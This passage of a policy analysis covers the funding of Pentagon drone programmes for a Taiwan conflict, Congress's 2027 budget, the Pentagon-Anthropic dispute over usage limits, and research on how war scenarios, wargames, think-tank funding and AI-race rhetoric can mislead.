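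Creating a new combatant command requires a law. Senators on the armed services committee had already proposed a command led by a four-star general in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The officials in charge say that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

### What Congress had approved by December 2026

By 9 December, Congress had approved almost none of this. It had passed no regular defence budget for 2027, and the government was running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December. House appropriators had proposed another temporary measure with an extra $2 billion for the Pentagon's cyber and AI programmes, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

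The reconciliation bill, which was meant to supply 98 per cent of DAWG's money, had stalled. Senate appropriators had doubted since June that it would pass (Novelly 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). In late November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" to pass it (Beinart 2026, *Coons*).

DAWG's small request in the regular budget had much more support. The House, the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee each backed the full $1 billion in their bills. The Senate committee also wanted to withhold some of DAWG's funds, along with some of Hegseth's travel money, until the Pentagon delivered overdue reports.

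Senate appropriators went further, adding $3 billion for DAWG to the regular budget in a draft released on 16 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). According to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, they spread the drone money across the armed services. If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion, DAWG's work would get about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon asked for, which would still be nearly 18 times its 2026 budget.

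The appropriators supported buying more drones but objected to the method of funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies build factories when they expect steady orders, and that "one-time infusions of cash" won't be enough. It adds that almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's money. The appropriators are defending their own power over the budget, but they have a point, because one year of high orders gives a company little reason to build a factory that will last for twenty.

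The appropriators also describe the threat differently from the Pentagon's overview. They list China first among the adversaries, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea, and then cite the shortages that American operations exposed in 2026. Their summary mentions Taiwan under foreign aid, as one of the partners in a $1 billion programme for the First Island Chain. The separate section on drone funding doesn't mention Taiwan.

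The annual defence policy bill was also unfinished. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. Even after the bill becomes law, DAWG would need an appropriation to get the money, because such a bill mostly authorises spending.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that if reconciliation failed, the Pentagon could give up some expensive traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Whether that would help Taiwan depends on which weapons the Pentagon gave up. Losing a few old vehicles would do little harm in the strait, but cutting anti-ship missiles would take away the weapon that did most of the damage in Pettyjohn and Campbell's raid calculation.

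### China in the dispute over companies' limits

Officials have also used competition with China to argue against restrictions on military AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude, which was then part of the Maven targeting system, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Michael told CBS News that the armed forces had to be prepared for what China was doing. Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

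Anthropic didn't dispute the need to compete. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported using AI to defend democracies against autocratic rivals, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control. The two sides disagreed about how far to trust the software and who should decide its uses.

Michael's appeal to China was too general to settle that. The drones in the Hellscape plan don't need a language model, so Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have had little effect on them. The limit could matter more if the Pentagon wanted a language model to direct a fleet of drones after people had lost contact with the drones.

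### Why spending rose as the warnings softened

The drone request grew as official warnings about Taiwan became milder. The January 2026 strategy ranked China second among its priorities, and in March the intelligence agencies judged that Beijing did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for drones in April. In October American officials called an invasion before 2028 unlikely, but Michael was still asking for the money in December.

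The comparison is weaker than it looks. Hicks and Sherman describe planning, budgeting and appropriation as a two-year cycle, which means much of the April request must predate the March assessment. The Pentagon's China report of December 2025 was also more alarming than that assessment.

Spending more can also make sense when war becomes less likely. A weapon's value depends on the chance of war multiplied by how much the weapon would reduce the damage. If officials halved their estimate of the risk but learned from Ukraine and Iran that drones were three times as useful as they had thought, the value of buying drones would rise by 50 per cent. This argument supports the request only if drones would be that useful around Taiwan, where the evidence is much thinner.

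Taiwan may never have been the main reason for these strategies and budgets. The commission on AI worried about technological leadership, and Replicator began as a plan to reform procurement. But the Pacific command's needs helped determine what Replicator bought, and Hicks publicly justified the programme as a response to China's numerical advantage. The scenario probably influenced the first $1 billion of spending more than the next $50 billion.

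Another explanation is that defence planners respond more to what China can do than to what it intends. That explains why spending didn't fall when the warnings softened, but not why it rose so sharply. The PLA didn't become four times as strong in a year, and Xi's purges had probably made it less ready for a large invasion. China's growing strength is also a lasting problem, and so a poor reason to put nearly all the money in a one-time bill.

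The recent wars explain the timing better. Ukraine had shown what millions of cheap drones could do, and Iranian drones had killed American soldiers weeks before the Pentagon published its request. The wars also explain why more than a quarter of the $53.6 billion is for defence against drones. Officials publicly gave the wars as their reason, and in this case there is little reason to doubt them.

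Politics partly explains the size of the request. The administration wanted to raise the whole defence budget by 44 per cent and expected a second reconciliation bill to fund part of it. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said officials had used that bill for "one time" increases and for fast-changing technology. DAWG was a convenient place to put the money because it was new and didn't have to commit to a particular design.

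Companies also wanted the money, and drone start-ups were eager for the Pentagon to announce their contracts because announcements help them attract investors. In April 2025 Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, called for spending $5 billion a year on Replicator and presented it partly as a way to rebuild the defence industry. This does not show that lobbying changed the amount of funding, and a company can profit from a weapon that the country needs.

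The wars and the prospect of a one-time bill together best explain the jump in drone spending in 2027, though China is a reason for building drones at all. The 2028 budget should be a better test. If the wars were the main reason for the jump, drone spending should level off as they end and the Pentagon restocks, even if the PLA keeps growing. If China was the main reason, the Pentagon should move the money into its regular budget and spend more of it on drones that can reach a ship in the strait.

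## Studies of how war scenarios persuade and mislead

A story about a future war can change readers' minds without giving them new evidence. This matters because far more people will read a vivid account of a landing on Taiwan than will check a wargame's rules or the assumptions in a raid calculation. Psychologists have measured part of this effect. Past intelligence errors and a scripted military exercise show that governments can mislead themselves in similar ways.

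### Why detail makes a story more believable

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

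The second event can't be more likely than the first, because every case of an invasion and a break is also a case of a break. If the chance of a break with an invasion was 0.1 per cent, and the chance of a break without one was 0.04 per cent, the total chance of a break was 0.14 per cent. Judging the combination more likely is called the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman thought the invasion misled people because it supplied a believable cause for a break. It is easier to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than how likely both are to happen. Students made the same mistake about natural disasters. They put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people at 2.2 per cent, but the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1 per cent.

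People make this mistake less often when the question is worded differently. In one version, students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When other students estimated how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, and also how many were over 55, only 11 per cent made the mistake.

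Pettyjohn and Campbell opened their March 2026 article on the Hellscape plan with a story set in 2029, in which Xi has ordered an invasion and underwater drones blow up the first troop ships 80 km from Taiwan. Each layer of the defence then works as planned, and the few soldiers who reach the beach can't get off it. The whole plan depends on the success of Taiwan's anti-aircraft missiles, which the story covers in one sentence.

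Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance of an invasion order by 2029, and each of the plan's four layers had an 80 per cent chance of working as described if the previous one had. The chance of the whole scenario happening would be about 4 per cent. Each step sounds reasonable, so it is easy to overlook how quickly the combined probability shrinks.

The plan may still be good, because a defence could stop a landing even if one layer failed. Its chance of success is therefore higher than the story's chance of coming true. Pettyjohn and Campbell present the story as an illustration and don't attach a probability to it. Stories like this help explain how the parts of a plan fit together, but they mislead readers who treat them as evidence that a war is coming or that the defence would work.

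### The missile gap

The best-known American case of an exaggerated military threat is the "missile gap". In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket developed as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). In December 1957, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 the agencies lowered their forecast to between 140 and 200 launchers by mid-1961.

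New evidence, much of it from satellites, then showed that even this was far too high. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) gives the agencies' revised estimate of September 1961 as 10 to 25 launchers. According to a later estimate published by the department, the Soviet Union had put its first type of ICBM on only four launchers, all at one complex.

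By the autumn of 1961 the United States had 185 ICBMs and more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs, according to The American Prospect (1994). The missile gap was in America's favour. The build-up continued after the error came to light. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as defence secretary, McNamara (1967) counted 1,000 Minuteman launchers on land and 656 launchers on submarines. The false alarm can't explain all of these launchers, because the Soviet force also grew, to more than 200 ICBM launchers by mid-1964. McNamara also thought that the United States should always prepare for a "worst plausible case".

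The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but very little about production. A draft briefing in the CIA's history says they would have preferred not to give numbers, but felt that the threat was too important to leave them out. Because the Soviet Union was so secretive, they did not take the lack of visible missile bases as a sign that there were none. They estimated what the Soviet Union could build and assumed that it would want to. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and wait for a better one. People who treat the PLA's 2027 readiness goal as an invasion date similarly infer a decision from an ability.

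In April 1960 an American working group contradicted the official estimate by finding only one operational Soviet ICBM site. British intelligence had much the same raw information and estimated the ICBM force more accurately, but did poorly on shorter-range missiles. The American estimate of medium-range missiles held up well in 1961. The ICBM error therefore came from particular assumptions about that weapon rather than a general habit of exaggeration.

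The US Air Force still disputed the lower numbers. In September 1961 its intelligence chief believed that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers, partly because he thought its "aggressive foreign policy" suggested it had many missiles. The Air Force stood to gain from a larger missile programme, but McNamara said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that its officers had misread thin data and were not trying to mislead anyone. If he was right, people can exaggerate a threat without being dishonest, because weak evidence leaves room for them to see what suits their organisation.

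### Warnings that were too mild

Officials later made the opposite mistake about ICBMs, underestimating how fast the Soviet Union would build them. For a time in the 1960s, McNamara said the American lead of three or four to one in nuclear missiles would last for the foreseeable future. *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, a newspaper report from that decade, describes the day he stopped saying so because Soviet construction had sped up. He then promised only a "substantial" lead. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

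In a more recent case, the Pentagon estimated in 2020 that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads and would at least double that number within a decade. By 2023 it estimated that China had more than 500. Part of the increase may be due to better counting, but the 2020 forecast was not alarmist.

A few cases can't show whether officials exaggerate more often than they understate. People also remember false alarms that cost billions and surprises that led to disaster, but forget the many estimates that were about right. The missile gap justifies checking the evidence behind a warning about China, but not assuming that the warning is false.

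### The exercise that refloated its ships

Millennium Challenge was a three-week, $250 million American military exercise in the summer of 2002. It involved 13,500 service members, some in computer simulations and others in the field. Zenko (2015) reconstructed it in *Millennium Challenge* from the official report and interviews with senior participants. The exercise was set in 2007 and was meant to test new ideas about winning quickly with better information and technology. A "blue" team of 350 people commanded the American forces, while a "red" team of 90 played an enemy that resembled Iraq or Iran.

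Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red team. When the Americans issued an ultimatum that included a demand for surrender, he decided to strike first. As the American fleet came into range, he fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and sent in speedboats packed with explosives. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

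The commander of the exercise, General Buck Kernan, had the ships refloated because real troops had a 36-hour window to practise a landing, which they couldn't do if the fleet stayed sunk. The organisers then forbade the red team to shoot at the aircraft bringing in the troops and told it to put its air defences out in the open. Van Riper stepped down as the red team's commander after six days, and the Americans won.

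According to Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), the report he wrote immediately afterwards, the organisers ruled that the attack had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship. They based this number on the "minimal ships needed" for the exercise to continue. He also wrote that the Americans fired 67 more missile interceptors than they could have had in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

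His report also describes a fault in the simulation that kept the fleet from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft during the surprise attack. The fault made little difference, since an expert who removed all of those hits concluded that the fleet would have lost only one fewer ship. But the attack was still an imperfect test, because it was a single event in an exercise with many artificial rules.

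Zenko argues that popular accounts rely too heavily on Van Riper's version. Van Riper already distrusted the ideas under test and wanted to expose their weaknesses, while Kernan had promised more freedom than the exercise could allow. Refloating the ships was reasonable, since ending a three-week exercise after ten minutes would have wasted most of the money. The organisers' mistake was to claim afterwards that the exercise had validated all 11 of its main concepts. They conceded in their final report that they had restricted the red team until "the end state was scripted", but the public did not see the report for about ten years.

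Van Riper's report took even longer to come out. Nate Jones requested it in 2013 while at the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, and the Pentagon released it in 2024. Jones thinks it foreshadowed problems American forces met in Iraq in 2003. The result that the organisers set aside is also relevant to Taiwan. Cheap boats and missiles attacking from several directions had overwhelmed an expensive fleet, which is roughly what Pettyjohn and Campbell hope would happen to a Chinese fleet.

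### Who runs the Pentagon's games

Two decades later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed Pentagon wargaming in *Defense Analysis* (2023). Officials and contractors acknowledged that all wargames are open to some bias. For example, a designer can choose assumptions that lead to a foregone conclusion. Officers who run games for their own superiors may want to avoid embarrassing them, and contractors may want to please customers who could rehire them. One military command suspected that an aerospace company had used a wargame to promote systems it was selling.

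These accounts come from interviews, so they show that the problems exist but not how common they are. The Pentagon also has some protection against these problems. The Naval War College and the Marine Corps say that their game designers don't report to the people who request the games, and federally funded research centres such as RAND can refuse work that would compromise their objectivity. GAO found 10 sets of quality guidelines in use, with 13 principles in common. But the Pentagon had no system for checking how well outside providers followed them, and its command in the Pacific relied almost entirely on outsiders to run its games.

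Some guidelines recommend intelligence analysts as the enemy players, because they know the most about the adversary. Others recommend officers with operational experience, because analysts may not know how to put together a workable plan.

Sharing results selectively can mislead people even if every game is fair. The Pentagon has a central archive of wargames, but most offices don't have to send it their reports and many don't. Suppose a new weapon succeeds in five games out of ten, and the offices responsible circulate all five successes but only one of the failures. Anyone who reads the reports will think it succeeds 83 per cent of the time.

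GAO made ten recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them. GAO's public record shows that the Pentagon has carried out three, which cover training and qualifications for wargame staff in the Navy, Air Force and Space Force. The other seven remain open, including those calling for a review of the risks of using outside providers and a common approach to sharing results. Officials who cite a classified game on Taiwan may therefore not know how many other games reached a different result.

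### Defence companies and think tanks

Much of the public work on a war over Taiwan comes from think tanks that accept money from defence companies. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* added up donations that 50 leading American think tanks disclosed from 2019 to 2023. Large defence contractors gave them more than $34.7 million, including $10.2 million to the Atlantic Council, $6.6 million to CNAS and $4.1 million to CSIS. RAND received $1.4 billion from the US government. The totals use the minimum where a think tank gave only a range, so the true amounts are probably higher.

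CNAS received another $1.42 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026). Japan also has an interest, since it would probably be drawn into a war over Taiwan, and it gave the 75 think tanks in the updated survey $3.1 million that year.

The Quincy Institute suggests that such money might explain why many think tanks supported the war with Iran. Its figures don't test that, which would require checking whether think tanks changed their positions after receiving money, or whether their positions differed from those of similar institutes that received none. Companies may instead give to researchers who already agree with them. The Quincy Institute also has its own position to promote, since it advocates military restraint.

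William Hartung, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, makes a broader charge of "threat inflation", arguing that supporters of higher military spending exaggerate China's abilities and intentions to keep money flowing to the arms industry. His best example is a commission on defence strategy that Congress set up during Trump's first term. It called for the Pentagon's budget to grow by 3 to 5 per cent a year above inflation, and most of its members had ties to arms companies. Hartung and Semler (2025) calculated in *Profits of War* that private companies received $2.4 trillion in Pentagon contracts from 2020 to 2024, about 54 per cent of the department's discretionary spending.

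Hartung is less convincing about China itself. He cites a report that calls China's strategy "inherently defensive" and points out that the United States has a more capable navy and more combat aircraft. But China could concentrate its forces around Taiwan, while American forces have commitments around the world. The PLA has also spent decades preparing to take the island, which Taiwan is unlikely to consider defensive.

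Funding is a reason to give a researcher's opinion less weight, but not to ignore it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a threat is serious. If an independent analyst would warn of a serious threat 80 per cent of the time and of one that isn't serious 20 per cent of the time, a warning should raise the reader's estimate to 80 per cent. If a funded analyst would warn of a serious threat 90 per cent of the time and of one that isn't serious 60 per cent of the time, a warning should raise the estimate only to 60 per cent.

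Readers don't have to take a study on trust when researchers publish their full method. CSIS explained the rules of its invasion game, and Pettyjohn and Campbell listed the eight probabilities behind their raid calculation, so anyone who thinks the hit rates are too generous can change them and recalculate. Knowing who funded the work doesn't reveal errors in the arithmetic. The Quincy Institute says that disclosing donors does not call a think tank's independence into question, and it gives both CSIS and CNAS four stars out of five for transparency. Eighteen of the 50 think tanks it rates, including the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reveal almost nothing about their donors.

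Publishing a study's method only partly addresses concerns about donor influence, because it doesn't show which questions the researchers chose not to ask. Donors could influence a field by paying for ten studies of invasions and none of quarantines, even if all ten were excellent. However, the studies' recommendations don't consistently favour the largest defence companies. CSIS recommends more long-range missiles, which Lockheed Martin makes, but also concrete shelters. CNAS recommends that Taiwan spend less on big American weapons and more on Taiwanese-made drones.

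### Talk of a race

The language around military AI can also persuade people before they see any evidence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives have promoted the idea that the United States must beat China at AI. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, wrote in an essay against safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Companies that would benefit from lighter regulation have a reason to say this, though they may also believe it.

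Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder. They treated an actual race and one side's victory in it as two further dangers. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing the United States to build superintelligence. His argument is compatible with the PLA's many purchases of military AI, since a country can buy software that tracks submarines without trying to build superintelligence.

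Paul Scharre of CNAS objects to the term "arms race" for a different reason. He argued in 2021 that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and that armed forces were spending only a small share of their budgets on it. The Pentagon's request for DAWG would weaken the second point if Congress funded it, but much of that money would go to drones and supplies rather than AI. Scharre still worries about the competition, mainly because he thinks each side will rush systems into service before testing them properly, which could happen without a large rise in spending.

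Fear of a rival seems to affect public opinion. In two survey experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans were significantly more willing to support developing autonomous weapons if they heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Support also rose when the weapons would protect American troops. The experiments measured immediate reactions to a few sentences, so they don't show how long the effect lasts or whether a good counterargument would reverse it.

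*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) uses a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, to examine where opinions on military AI come from. If people judge military AI much as they judge AI in general, a frightening story about Taiwan may affect their support for it less than their everyday experience with chatbots does. If instead their worries about killer robots spread to every military use, including logistics and office work, a debate about drones that choose their own targets could turn them against harmless software.

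### Questions to ask about a scenario

- How likely is the outcome without the story around it, and how likely is each step?
- Does the scenario begin after a leader has decided to attack? If so, what is the evidence for that decision?
- Is the evidence about what a rival could do, what it has built or what it intends?
- Has anyone played or calculated the same war without the recommended weapon, or with the money spent on something else?
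- Did the organisers overrule any results, and have they published the runs that went badly?
- Who paid for the work, who sells what it recommends, and can an outsider check the calculations?
- What have the same people predicted before, and were they right?
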